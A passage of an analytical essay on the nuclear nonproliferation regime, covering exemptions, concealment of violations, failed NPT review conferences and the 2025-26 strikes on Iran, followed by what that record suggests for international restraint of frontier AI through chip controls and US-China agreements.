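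The study also counts each programme as one violation, whether other states bomb it or ignore it. Kaplow thought this made his estimate too low, because harsh punishment of a few violators should encourage others to comply and so offset some of the damage. If so, unpunished violations must do more harm than his average suggests, which would support the critics of exemptions. The inference is reasonable, but he did not test it.

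Kaplow's policy advice went further than his data. He thought the United States should have put more pressure on Saudi Arabia, which took about twenty years after joining the treaty to bring its safeguards agreement into force. He also wanted Washington to deny South Korea technology that could help with a weapons programme, arguing that even the appearance of a violation can damage the regime. Both suggestions may be sensible, but his results do not show that tolerating a late safeguards agreement leads any state to build a bomb, because he deliberately did not count late agreements as violations.

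### Hiding a violation to protect the rule

If news of a violation does the damage, an enforcer that cannot stop a violator might do better to keep quiet. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson worked out when this makes sense. They argued that exposing violations can also weaken a rule, whereas most scholars assume that exposure strengthens it by shaming the violator and reassuring everyone else. In what they called the pessimism mechanism, a government learns that cheating is more common than it thought and concludes that it would lose less respect by cheating too. In the threat mechanism, a government learns of a particular danger, such as a neighbour building a bomb, and wants a bomb of its own for protection.

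Their model has an enforcer, a possible violator and an onlooker. The enforcer knows whether the violator is building a bomb, and the onlooker does not. The onlooker's choice is the heart of it. Let:

- *w* be what the onlooker loses by breaking the rule;
- *b* be what it gains from a bomb if the violator has none;
- *d* be the extra protection a bomb gives it if the violator does have one;
- *r* be the probability, in the onlooker's eyes, that the violator has one.

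The onlooker builds a bomb if *b* + *rd* is greater than *w*. With *w* = 5, *b* = 2 and *d* = 6, it builds only if *r* is greater than one half. It therefore abstains if it is sure the violator has no bomb (*r* = 0), because 2 is less than 5, and builds if it is sure the violator has one (*r* = 1), because 8 is more than 5.

The enforcer should therefore publicise a violation if publicity and pressure will make the violator stop, or if the news will not bother the onlooker. It has reason to hide a violation only when it can't reverse the violation and the news would probably lead the onlooker to commit one too.

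The onlooker knows all this, so the enforcer's silence only partly reassures it. Suppose the onlooker starts with a 40 per cent suspicion that the violator badly wants a bomb, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the enforcer can stop such a state. If the enforcer stays silent, either the violator never badly wanted a bomb (60 chances in 100) or it did and the enforcer could not stop it (20 in 100). The onlooker's estimate that the violator badly wants a bomb therefore falls to 20 out of 80, or 25 per cent. That is well below one half, so the secrecy succeeds in keeping the onlooker from seeking a bomb itself.

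This mathematical model covers only the threat mechanism. Carnegie and Carson assumed that a state's willingness to comply does not depend on how many others comply, which rules out the kind of contagion in the ten-state example. Their evidence for pessimism comes from documents.

### Thirteen cases

Carnegie and Carson studied cases in which the United States knew something about a secret nuclear programme that others did not. They used declassified American records to find out what officials expected in each case, then checked whether the United States kept the information to itself.

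| What American officials expected | What the theory predicts | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The violator won't stop, and others may follow | Hide the violation | Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |
| The violator won't stop, but others probably won't follow | Publicise it | Argentina, Brazil |
| The violator will probably stop | Publicise it | North Korea, Iraq after 1990, Taiwan, South Korea, Libya, Algeria |

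By their coding, the United States did what the theory predicts in all thirteen.

Before the 1969 understanding with Israel, American officials worried that an Israeli bomb would lead Arab states to ask for Soviet nuclear protection and eventually to want weapons of their own. They also worried about countries with no quarrel with Israel. A State Department memo warned that a known Israeli capability would make other states that could build nuclear weapons more likely to do so and less likely to sign the NPT. Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself."

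India's 1974 nuclear test was public, so American officials hid their assessment of what it meant. Carnegie and Carson recount in their appendix that intelligence analysts expected India to make weapons covertly, while the State Department told its embassy in New Delhi to keep its comments "low-key". An internal review in 1985 concluded that the nonproliferation regime could survive an isolated event like this because its members "can pretend nothing has happened".

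Favouritism could explain some of the same decisions. Carnegie and Carson doubted that the United States simply covered up for its friends and exposed its enemies, since neither India nor Iraq was an ally. South Korea and Taiwan are better evidence for their view, because both were close partners and the United States exposed both. But the exposure of South Korea was gentle. American officials spoke privately to the country's potential suppliers and leaked the story to newspapers, and Carnegie and Carson counted this as publicity.

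Pakistan and Iraq fit the favouritism explanation rather well. Carnegie and Carson concede that the legal threat to Pakistan's aid gave the Reagan administration another reason to keep quiet. They argue that the United States had already planned to conceal Pakistan's nuclear programme before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan so useful. Yet they also report that the United States did not try to hide the programme before 1980 and gave France intelligence about it. In the late 1980s American officials knew that Iraq was pursuing the bomb and kept quiet while they wanted more trade with it. They began to publicise the Iraqi programme after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

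In several of these cases the two motives favored the same policy, and the documents show that officials had both. The documents are convincing evidence that American governments feared contagion and sometimes acted on that fear. They do not establish whether the fear was justified, because other states' reactions to secrets that were kept are hard to observe.

### Whether secrecy lasts

Carnegie and Carson thought that hiding violations works for a while but then becomes less effective. In their appendix, they considered a game that lasts many rounds, in which the onlooker picks up bits of information on its own and grows more suspicious.

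In the earlier example, this could happen quickly. The onlooker starts with a 25 per cent estimate that the violator has a bomb. Suppose it hears a rumour that is twice as likely to circulate if the violator has a bomb as if it has none. Its estimate rises to 40 per cent. A second, independent rumour of the same quality raises it to 57 per cent, which is above one half, so the onlooker builds its own bomb. By then it has also learned to distrust the enforcer. It can no longer take much reassurance from the enforcer's silence, so even an innocent state may frighten it.

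By this reasoning, Israel's exemption should have collapsed long ago. *The New York Times* reported on its arsenal in 1970, and for decades hardly any government has doubted that the arsenal exists. American officials had expected leaks and hoped only to keep Israel's bomb from becoming "an established international fact", which some thought might delay other states by five to ten years. The understanding has held for more than half a century, and Egypt, the neighbour those officials worried about most, joined the NPT and has built no bomb.

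One possible reason is that Egypt had less to gain from a bomb than American officials feared. Another is that secrecy served a different purpose from the one in the model. As with the other untested bombs that Rabinowitz and Miller studied, the neighbours could pretend to believe the denials. This gave both sides a convenient excuse for doing nothing, which could still hold even as leaks revealed more about the bomb.

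The other four concealed programmes became public in the 1990s, through the Indian and Pakistani tests, South Africa's own disclosure and the inspections in Iraq. None of these revelations set off the wave of new programmes that American officials had feared. In Kaplow's data, Syria was the only member to start a programme after the 1998 tests, and it did so in 2001 for reasons that had little to do with South Asia.

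Delay may therefore be more valuable than it seems. Carnegie and Carson thought the rule was most fragile in its first decade, when one visible violation could have persuaded many governments that it would not last. By the time of a similar shock in 1998, almost every state had joined the treaty and most were already committed to it. In the terms of the ten-state example, some states' demands had probably fallen by then, so the rule could survive an exemption that would have ruined it in 1969.

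The model also leaves out another disadvantage of secrecy. While the United States kept quiet about Iraq, governments that might have stopped selling it equipment had less reason to refuse. Peh and Park, who judge the treaty mainly by whether it detects violations, would count this as a serious loss. Carnegie and Carson suggested that an international inspectorate is less likely to hide information because many states take part in its work. They thought the IAEA may have gained its wider powers in the 1990s partly because governments feared that American concealment was damaging the regime. This interpretation is plausible, but they did not test it.

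### Why nuclear dominoes rarely fall

The fear that one new nuclear state will lead to others, usually called the domino theory, is much older than the NPT and has a poor record as a forecast. In his doctoral dissertation, summarised in the Belfer Center's *Does Proliferation Beget Proliferation?*, the political scientist Philipp Bleek found that states whose rivals pursue the bomb are much more likely to explore the option themselves. In most cases, however, they are no more likely to start a weapons programme or acquire weapons.

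The distinction between exploring nuclear weapons and building them explains much of the disagreement about whether proliferation has a domino effect. A government that commissions a secret study after its rival's test looks to a foreign intelligence service as if it is following the rival, but most such studies lead to nothing more than a report.

Bleek gave several reasons why a state might not build nuclear weapons in response to a rival's. Nuclear weapons are better for defending territory than for taking it, so a rival's bomb may be less threatening than it first appears. Some rivalries are not bitter enough to justify the effort. Many states lack the money or the engineers, or face opposition at home, and some can rely on a nuclear-armed ally.

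Argentina and Brazil illustrate the point about rivalry. Each had a nuclear programme that alarmed outsiders, and the United States publicised both. According to Carnegie and Carson, American pressure annoyed the two governments so much that it helped bring them together. They had been discussing nuclear matters since 1967, and neither thought the other was about to use a bomb against it. Both programmes ended in 1990.

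Kaplow's results are partly consistent with Bleek's on rivals. The odds of having a programme were two to three times as high for NPT members whose rivals had or sought the bomb, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the difference could easily be due to chance. The rivalry measure is also the only part of his models where Israel's arsenal should count, as a rival's weapon for Egypt or Syria.

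His figures give less support to the idea that allies' promises stop proliferation from spreading from one state to another. Members with a nuclear-armed ally had more than ten times the odds of seeking the bomb. South Korea, North Korea and Romania all did so while formally allied to a nuclear power. The alliances probably did not cause this, since states in danger are more likely to want both an ally and a bomb. Still, a signed treaty seems to reassure states less than intended, and South Korea began its programme when it had started to doubt American protection.

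The Middle East fits the domino theory better than other regions do. Four of the nine members that sought the bomb (Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria) are in or near the neighbourhood of Israel, which has the region's only exempted arsenal. American analysts in 1979 thought that Iraq's programme had already aroused Syria's interest and might revive Iran's. But Iran and Iraq fought an eight-year war with each other and had plenty of reason to want a bomb apart from Israel. Egypt, which had fought Israel four times by 1973, did not build one. If Israel's exemption contributed to the region's programmes, it was one cause among several.

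Nicholas Miller thinks scholars have become too dismissive of nuclear dominoes, the idea that one state's acquisition of nuclear weapons leads others to seek them. In an article on China's 1964 test, he argued that more states reacted to it than people now remember. Only India went on to acquire nuclear weapons because of the test, but Miller attributed the lack of other cases largely to the United States, which saw the danger and worked to stop them. In H-Diplo/ISSF's roundtable on Miller's later book, Matthew Fuhrmann accepted that American officials greatly feared dominoes after the Chinese test, but pointed out that some had feared them earlier.

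Miller's argument changes what the absence of a nuclear domino effect implies about exemptions. If states abstained from nuclear weapons for their own reasons, the United States could exempt a friendly state without worrying much about the rest. If they abstained because of US pressure, the exemption was safe only because enforcement continued everywhere else. Both explanations predict the same absence of a domino effect, and Bleek's reasons and Miller's probably both contributed to it.

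South Korea's nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s could have helped to show whether a tolerated violation leads others to break the rules. American officials wrote in 1975 that a South Korean bomb would have a serious effect on Japan, which had the money and skill to build its own. The United States then forced South Korea to stop, so nobody found out whether Japan would have followed.

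## Whether exceptions or great-power rivalry weaken the order more

The exemptions for Israel, India and Pakistan did not lead many other states to start weapons programmes, but a regime can weaken long before another state builds a bomb. NPT members hold a review conference about every five years to judge how well they have kept the treaty and agree on what to do next. The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed document.

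Critics of the nuclear hierarchy would blame the exceptions for weakening the order. The theory of superpower collusion suggests instead that the great powers may have become too hostile to one another to uphold the rule together.

### Three failed conferences

Review conferences decide by consensus, so any member can prevent an agreement. The last three ended over these disputes:

| Year | Who objected | The dispute |
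|---|---|---|
| 2015 | United States, Britain, Canada | Plans for a meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2022 | Russia | Text on a Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russian forces occupied |
| 2026 | United States and Iran | Whether to fault Iran, and whether to criticise the attacks on it |

The 2015 dispute directly concerned an exception. When the members made the treaty permanent in 1995, they adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East without weapons of mass destruction, which would mean disarming Israel. The 2010 conference promised a 2012 meeting on such a zone, but it never took place. Under the 2015 draft, the UN Secretary-General would have had to convene one by March 2016, and the three objectors rejected the terms. In effect, they let the conference fail in order to shield Israel, which had never joined the treaty.

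By 2015, Israel's exemption was more than forty years old. Members of the Nonproliferation Treaty had agreed on final documents at the 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010 review conferences despite it, and the 2010 agreement came less than two years after the waiver for India. Because Israel's exemption had not changed, it cannot by itself explain why members agreed in 2010 but not in 2015. Broken promises about a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction might explain the difference, since each one gave Egypt and other Arab governments less reason to accept another.

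The failure of the 2022 NPT review conference supports the rivalry explanation. Russia alone blocked the agreement, months after invading Ukraine, because the draft mentioned the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Critics of hierarchy could reply that a nuclear power had attacked a country that gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in the 1990s, partly in return for a Russian promise to respect its borders. That grievance is serious, but it concerns a great power's own conduct and has little to do with exemptions for friends.

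The last government to object may also get too much of the blame, because governments that disliked a text could let another block it. Hassan Elbahtimy, a researcher who attended the 2026 conference, recalled in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) that the clashes of 2015 and 2022 had hidden widespread disappointment with weak drafts.

### The 2026 conference

Both explanations apply to the third failure. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Iran rejected the statement and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that he could not get agreement and never put the text to a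 decision, so no government had to block it in public.

The draft singled out one member for breaking its obligations without mentioning who had bombed that member, the kind of selectivity that critics of hierarchy complain about. But Russia was also protecting a partner, and the drafters dropped a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear weapons, apparently because Russia objected, to the annoyance of South Korea and Japan. They also dropped a reference to safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia plant. Rivalry seems to have led to more exceptions, because each side could keep criticism of itself or its partners out of a document that needed everyone's consent.

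The five recognised nuclear powers still worked together on one matter, the wording on disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball describe them as methodically removing specific commitments to reduce their arsenals and their reliance on them. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists deletions between the first draft and the last, including a reference to pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, criticism of the expansion of arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely.

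The great powers could not agree on how to treat Iran or North Korea, but they did agree to protect their own position, which is evidence against the view that they have simply stopped cooperating. Critics who see the treaty as a cartel would expect this. But it diluted the draft, which according to Elbahtimy left many of the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to whether it passed.

Those supporters still had not given up on the treaty. The United States tried to remove language supporting the nuclear test ban treaty, but most of the other members kept it in. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, counted this as a bright spot in a conference where members voiced strong support for the treaty but took only weak action.

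### A conference that succeeded

The 1985 conference is a useful comparison. Israel had destroyed Iraq's safeguarded Osirak reactor four years earlier. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), nuclear arsenals were then close to their Cold War peak, and outsiders were worried about the programmes of South Africa and Brazil. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless worked together, and the conference agreed on a document by consensus.

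Agreement was possible in 1985 because the superpowers wanted it, even though a state outside the treaty had attacked a member's inspected reactor, as in 2025. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the rivalry explanation. But the American role differed too. In 1981 the United States voted with the rest of the Security Council to condemn Israel's raid, whereas in 2025 it joined the bombing, so an American delegation could hardly have accepted in 2026 what its predecessors accepted in 1985.

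Cooperation between the superpowers did not guarantee success either. The conferences of 1980 and 1990 failed to agree on a final document, mainly because of disputes over a nuclear test ban. The 2005 conference also failed, at a time when no other power rivaled the United States. Good relations among the great powers seem to make agreement easier, but there have been too few conferences to tell how much easier.

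### Enforcement by bombing

In June 2025 Israel, a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, attacked the safeguarded enrichment plants of Iran, a treaty member, and the United States soon joined the attacks. Neither the treaty nor the Agency's statute provides for members to enforce the rules by bombing, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls the strikes illegal.

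Judged only as enforcement, the strikes achieved something. They destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). A government considering a secret weapons programme now has an example of what might happen to it.

The strikes also left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear program. The Agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, but it has been unable to verify Iran's stockpile since June 2025. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that shortly before the war, Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began but had to cancel. The Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is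 or whether it contains nuclear material.

Inspectors still had some access after the first war. In late June 2025, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, complaining that the Agency had failed to condemn the attacks, but in November the IAEA (2025) reported that its inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This time they mostly struck command centres, air defences, missile and drone sites, and airfields, so the second war is harder to describe as enforcement of a nuclear rule. In the quarter before the Agency's November 2026 board meeting, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant, probably in large part because of the second war.

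### Iran's position at the end of 2026

In November 2026, Iran told the IAEA that talks about resuming inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks. It also said it had a "firm commitment" to resume meeting its safeguards obligations once legal and practical conditions allowed. President Masoud Pezeshkian had said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

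Parliament has taken a harder line. In September, state broadcaster Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported a bill to leave the treaty. On 23 November, the chairman of parliament's national security committee said parliament was ready to pass such a law quickly once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). Press TV's *Tehran rejects IAEA’s ‘entirely unreasonable’ inspection of bombed nuclear sites* (2026) quotes a senior member of parliament calling the request to inspect the sites "entirely unreasonable".

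Iran has therefore stayed in the treaty while keeping inspectors away from most of what they want to see. The threat to leave may be partly a bargaining tool. An interim memorandum in June called on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium in return for temporary sanctions relief (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). Fighting continued, but by November the two governments were quietly negotiating again (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026).

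After the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in September, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman argued that the attacks had caused its non-compliance (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). Accounts differ on which finding led to the referral. *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (ABC News, 2026) traces it to the June 2025 finding, which concerned old uranium traces. The Arms Control Association traces it to a June 2026 finding, made after Iran had refused access to the bombed sites. Iran's argument has some force against the 2026 finding but none against the 2025 one, which came before the bombing.

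For other governments, the attacks on Iran raise the penalty for coming close to a bomb, but they also suggest that inspections do not protect a state from attack and that having a bomb might. North Korea built a bomb and has not suffered such an attack, but it also has artillery within range of Seoul and a Chinese ally, so the bomb may not be the main reason. No state has yet left the treaty or started a known weapons programme in response to the attacks.

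### What changed between two votes

If unequal treatment were eroding consent, governments should have become less willing to act against Iran after a nuclear-armed state outside the Nonproliferation Treaty bombed it. Votes by the IAEA's Board are a rough test of this.

| Vote on Iran | For | Against | Abstained | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006 (report to the Security Council) | 27 | 3 | 5 | For |
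| June 2025 (finding of non-compliance) | 19 | 3 | 11 | Against |
| September 2026 (report to the Security Council) | 23 | 3 | 8 | Against |

Support on the Board for acting against Iran was higher after the attacks than the day before they began. Some of the Board's members changed in between, and Iran had given them new reasons for concern by shutting out inspectors, so the rise does not show that governments approved of the bombing. But the rise is hard to reconcile with a general collapse of consent.

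The important difference from 2006 is that Russia and China have changed sides. After the 2006 referral, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it did not. Both countries have now joined Iran in condemning the referral. A majority of the Board still wants to enforce the rule, but Russia and China no longer do, and either can veto enforcement in the Security Council.

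One tool from the cooperative period still works formally. The 2015 nuclear agreement allowed UN sanctions on Iran to return by a procedure that no permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, and the European Union called on all UN members to apply the six restored resolutions in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026). Russia and China deny that the move was legal, which makes the sanctions much weaker than those they once helped to enforce.

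### The regime with several great powers

In 2022, Gibbons and Stephen Herzog argued that the regime depends on wide membership, adaptability, enforcement and a sense of fairness, which two superpowers, and later the United States alone, had mostly sustained. They expected the first three to be harder to maintain in a world with several great powers, because more governments have to agree and a state under pressure has more powers to turn to for support.

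When the United States forced Taiwan to stop suspicious nuclear work in the 1970s, the Soviet Union did not offer to help Taiwan instead. By contrast, Russia has supplied reactors to Egypt and Belarus without insisting on the Additional Protocol. Gibbons and Herzog noted that inspectors had never caught a state cheating while it had a protocol in force, so this competition for customers could harm nonproliferation. They also noted that Russia and China did not champion a 2010 American proposal, made after North Korea's exit, to make withdrawal from the treaty harder.

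Rivalry only partly explains these examples. Many states without nuclear weapons were also wary of new obligations, and the United States has since signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that does not require the protocol. Gibbons and Herzog thought a more even distribution of power might improve fairness by giving smaller states more influence. If so, the same change could both weaken enforcement and address some complaints about hierarchy.

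Petrovics traces the decline in cooperation in more detail. Russia helped negotiate the 2015 agreement with Iran and supported UN sanctions on North Korea. Its cooperation began to falter after the United States abandoned the Iran agreement in 2018, and largely collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and came to rely on Iranian and North Korean weapons. China began calling for relief from the sanctions on North Korea in 2018 and has become one of Iran's largest oil customers.

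Petrovics argues that the United States, Russia and China would all still gain from cooperating. If Russia and China protect Iran and North Korea, they may find more American nuclear weapons, or new Japanese and South Korean ones, near their borders. Petrovics proposes starting with easy steps, such as repairing the hotlines between the three capitals and extending the limits in New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian strategic weapons, for a year. The three countries would then hold talks on capping certain weapons at equal numbers.

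Events have not gone that way so far. New START expired a month after the proposal appeared. At the review conference, Russia and China urged the United States to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. The United States proposed multilateral talks instead, and the Chinese representative dismissed them as an attempt to shift responsibility for disarmament onto others. Petrovics rightly observes that earlier agreements often came at times of great tension, but a list of successes does not show how often tension produced no agreement.

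The American withdrawal from the Iran agreement also shows why the two explanations are hard to separate, because unequal enforcement and rivalry can each worsen the other. The United States punished a state that was keeping its side of a deal, which gave Russia and China less reason to trust American enforcement. Their refusal to act through the Security Council in turn leaves enforcement to governments willing to use force or impose sanctions alone, and these choose targets according to their own interests.

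Even so, the evidence suggests that rivalry has done more damage recently. The main exemptions are decades old, and they did not stop the regime from reaching agreements and imposing joint sanctions. Russia and China helped to enforce the rule against Iran in 2006 but no longer do. Exceptions matter most when they lead to a specific unkept promise, as with the Middle East zone in 2015.

### What would count as decay

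So far this damage has affected conferences and enforcement, but the regime still seems to be serving the treaty's purpose, which is to keep the number of nuclear-armed states low. Six states, counting Israel, had nuclear weapons when the treaty came into force in 1970. India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa built them later, and South Africa then gave them up. No other state has acquired them since North Korea's first test in 2006, and almost every state belongs to the treaty.

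Neither the number of nuclear arsenals nor the number of treaty members gives good early warning that the regime is weakening. Building a bomb takes years, so the number of arsenals would rise only long after governments had lost faith in the regime. A state can also remain in the treaty while cooperating less, as Iran is doing. The small number of arsenals may also owe more to American protection of allies than to the treaty.

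Failed conferences have the opposite weakness, because they are easy to observe but may mean little. After the 2026 conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that members' legal obligations remained in force. Some experts had argued beforehand that the treaty did not need an agreed document. Elbahtimy considered this a comforting mistake, because a treaty's strength depends on its members' continued willingness to accept and invest in it, and three conferences in a row had never failed before.

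Agreement at the 2026 conference could also have been a bad sign. Chatham House judged that even the final draft significantly weakened earlier commitments. If the conference had adopted it, anyone counting agreed documents would have recorded a recovery, even though the nuclear powers would have promised less than before.

Hedging, which means moving closer to the ability to build a bomb without deciding to build one, is probably a better early indicator. It includes enriching uranium without a clear civilian need, refusing stricter inspections and debating nuclear weapons openly. Such behaviour is ambiguous, since a country may want enrichment for fuel or prestige, and Japan has had the skill to build a bomb for decades without doing so. The reasons governments give therefore matter. Petrovics attributes the growing interest in nuclear protection among American allies in Europe and Asia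 mainly to the Russian, Chinese and North Korean build-ups. South Korea's demand for the same enrichment rights as Saudi Arabia fits the exceptions explanation better.

An Iranian withdrawal from the treaty would be the clearest sign of decay since North Korea's, and its aftermath would help show whether exceptions or rivalry weaken the order more. If Russia and China pressed Iran to return or to accept inspections outside the treaty, the great powers would still be acting on their common interest in stopping new arsenals, despite their quarrels. If they protected Iran while its neighbours began to hedge, rivalry would look like the greater danger. Critics of exceptions would have their best evidence if distant states with no reason to fear an Iranian bomb also reduced their cooperation, citing the attacks.

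## What the nuclear record suggests for a regime restraining frontier AI

Great-power rivalry began to damage the nuclear order only after decades of joint enforcement. A regime to restrain frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) would face such rivalry from the start, because the United States and China build most of these systems and compete to lead.

Proposals for an AI regime borrow heavily from the nuclear one. Some would have a club of supplier countries control chips and models, some would have the United States and China agree on limits and enforce them on other states, and some would set up a body open to every state. The nuclear record suggests testing these designs against four conditions that held for nuclear weapons. Few countries could supply the technology for a bomb. Each superpower stood to lose if its own friends acquired one. Most states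 abstained by choice, so the great powers had few to coerce. Inspectors could check compliance without exposing too many of a country's other secrets.

### A club of chip suppliers

Training a frontier system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed that governments treat these chips as they treat enriched uranium. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.)

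The best argument advocates of chip controls make is that chips are physical objects, so officials can count them. Advocates also cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests, which suggests that a group without chips could not build a dangerous system. Sellers would need a licence naming each buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips had stayed where the buyer declared them. Unlike uranium, a chip could estimate its own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from known points, and its makers could program it to shut down in the wrong country.

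Hendrycks and his co-authors mainly want to deny chips to terrorists and small hostile states. They do not expect to keep advanced AI from China, partly because guarding secrets against a superpower's spies would mean losing the many Chinese researchers at American AI companies. American chip export controls, by contrast, have mainly targeted China since 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration also tried to regulate chip sales to the rest of the world, with a rule that sorted countries into three tiers.

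| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced American chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 allies, including Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea | Unlimited |
| Second | About 120 countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | Capped |
| Third | China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo | None |

The counts come from Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The middle tier cut across alliances. It included Israel, the usual example of a nuclear exemption, and two NATO members, Poland and Portugal, according to Bean's *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions*. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the caps could rise if chip buyers met strict security standards or if a country reached an understanding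 with the US government. The rule therefore combined common terms with tailored deals, roughly the mix recommended under Verdier's model of the nuclear regime.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The Commerce Department then planned to negotiate with countries individually, according to Digital Watch's *US scraps Biden AI chip export rule*. In November 2025 it allowed G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips.

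The quarrel gives some support to critics of nuclear hierarchy, who would expect friendly governments to resent being openly ranked lower. Those governments had more cause for resentment than NPT members, which had at least agreed to the treaty's terms. But the complaint about second-tier status came from an administration that wanted to discredit its predecessor's rule, and American companies had also objected to the rule.

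The United States brought back a narrower ranking of countries in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, far fewer than are needed to train a frontier system. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because American officials fear the chips will be diverted to China. Sales to qualifying American companies in those five countries are exempt as long as the exporter reports them. A Malaysian company may therefore have to wait for its supplier to get a licence, while a qualifying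 American competitor in Malaysia does not.

These chip controls resemble CoCom, the committee through which Western governments withheld strategic goods from the Soviet bloc until 1994, more than they resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Soviet Union was a founding member of the suppliers group, whereas the chip controls are directed at China, the other leading power. Welcoming the November rule, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP said that America's best chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). CoCom may have slowed the Soviet Union, but it gave the Soviet government no reason to help restrain other countries.

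### An agreement between the United States and China

If the United States and China both controlled their exports, a third state could not play one off against the other. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that China would cooperate out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia to secure its nuclear material because neither wanted it to reach terrorists. Likewise, neither the United States nor China would gain if terrorists got an AI system that could help them engineer a virus. Governments could begin by agreeing that nobody may publish the weights of a system with the skills of an expert virologist. (Weights are the numbers that a system learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it.)

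Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain the great powers themselves. Large data centres are hard to protect from hackers or missiles, so each power could disable a rival's project that looked like a bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and they think the threat would also give each side leverage to demand inspections.

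The nuclear record is not very encouraging for a regime restraining frontier AI. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China got the bomb. Israel and the United States did attack Iran's programme in 2025, and inspectors lost track of the uranium.

So far American and Chinese leaders have agreed mainly to keep talking. They discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, and chips that the United States had licensed for China had not shipped by September (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). At a Washington summit that month, President Xi Jinping urged safeguards while President Trump resisted them (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*). The summit still produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for defusing serious incidents, though Berkowitz (2026),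 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had specified which incidents would count.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The American treasury secretary said they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this will work.

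Nothing the United States and China have announced so far limits the AI systems either may build or commits either to restrain a third state. But the superpowers also began modestly, setting up their own hotline in 1963, five years before they opened the NPT for signature. The United States and China can still state a common aim on nuclear weapons. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that, after the September summit, both said Iran should honour its commitment not to develop them. That statement required little of China, which voted in the same month against reporting Iran to the Security Council.

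### A body open to every state

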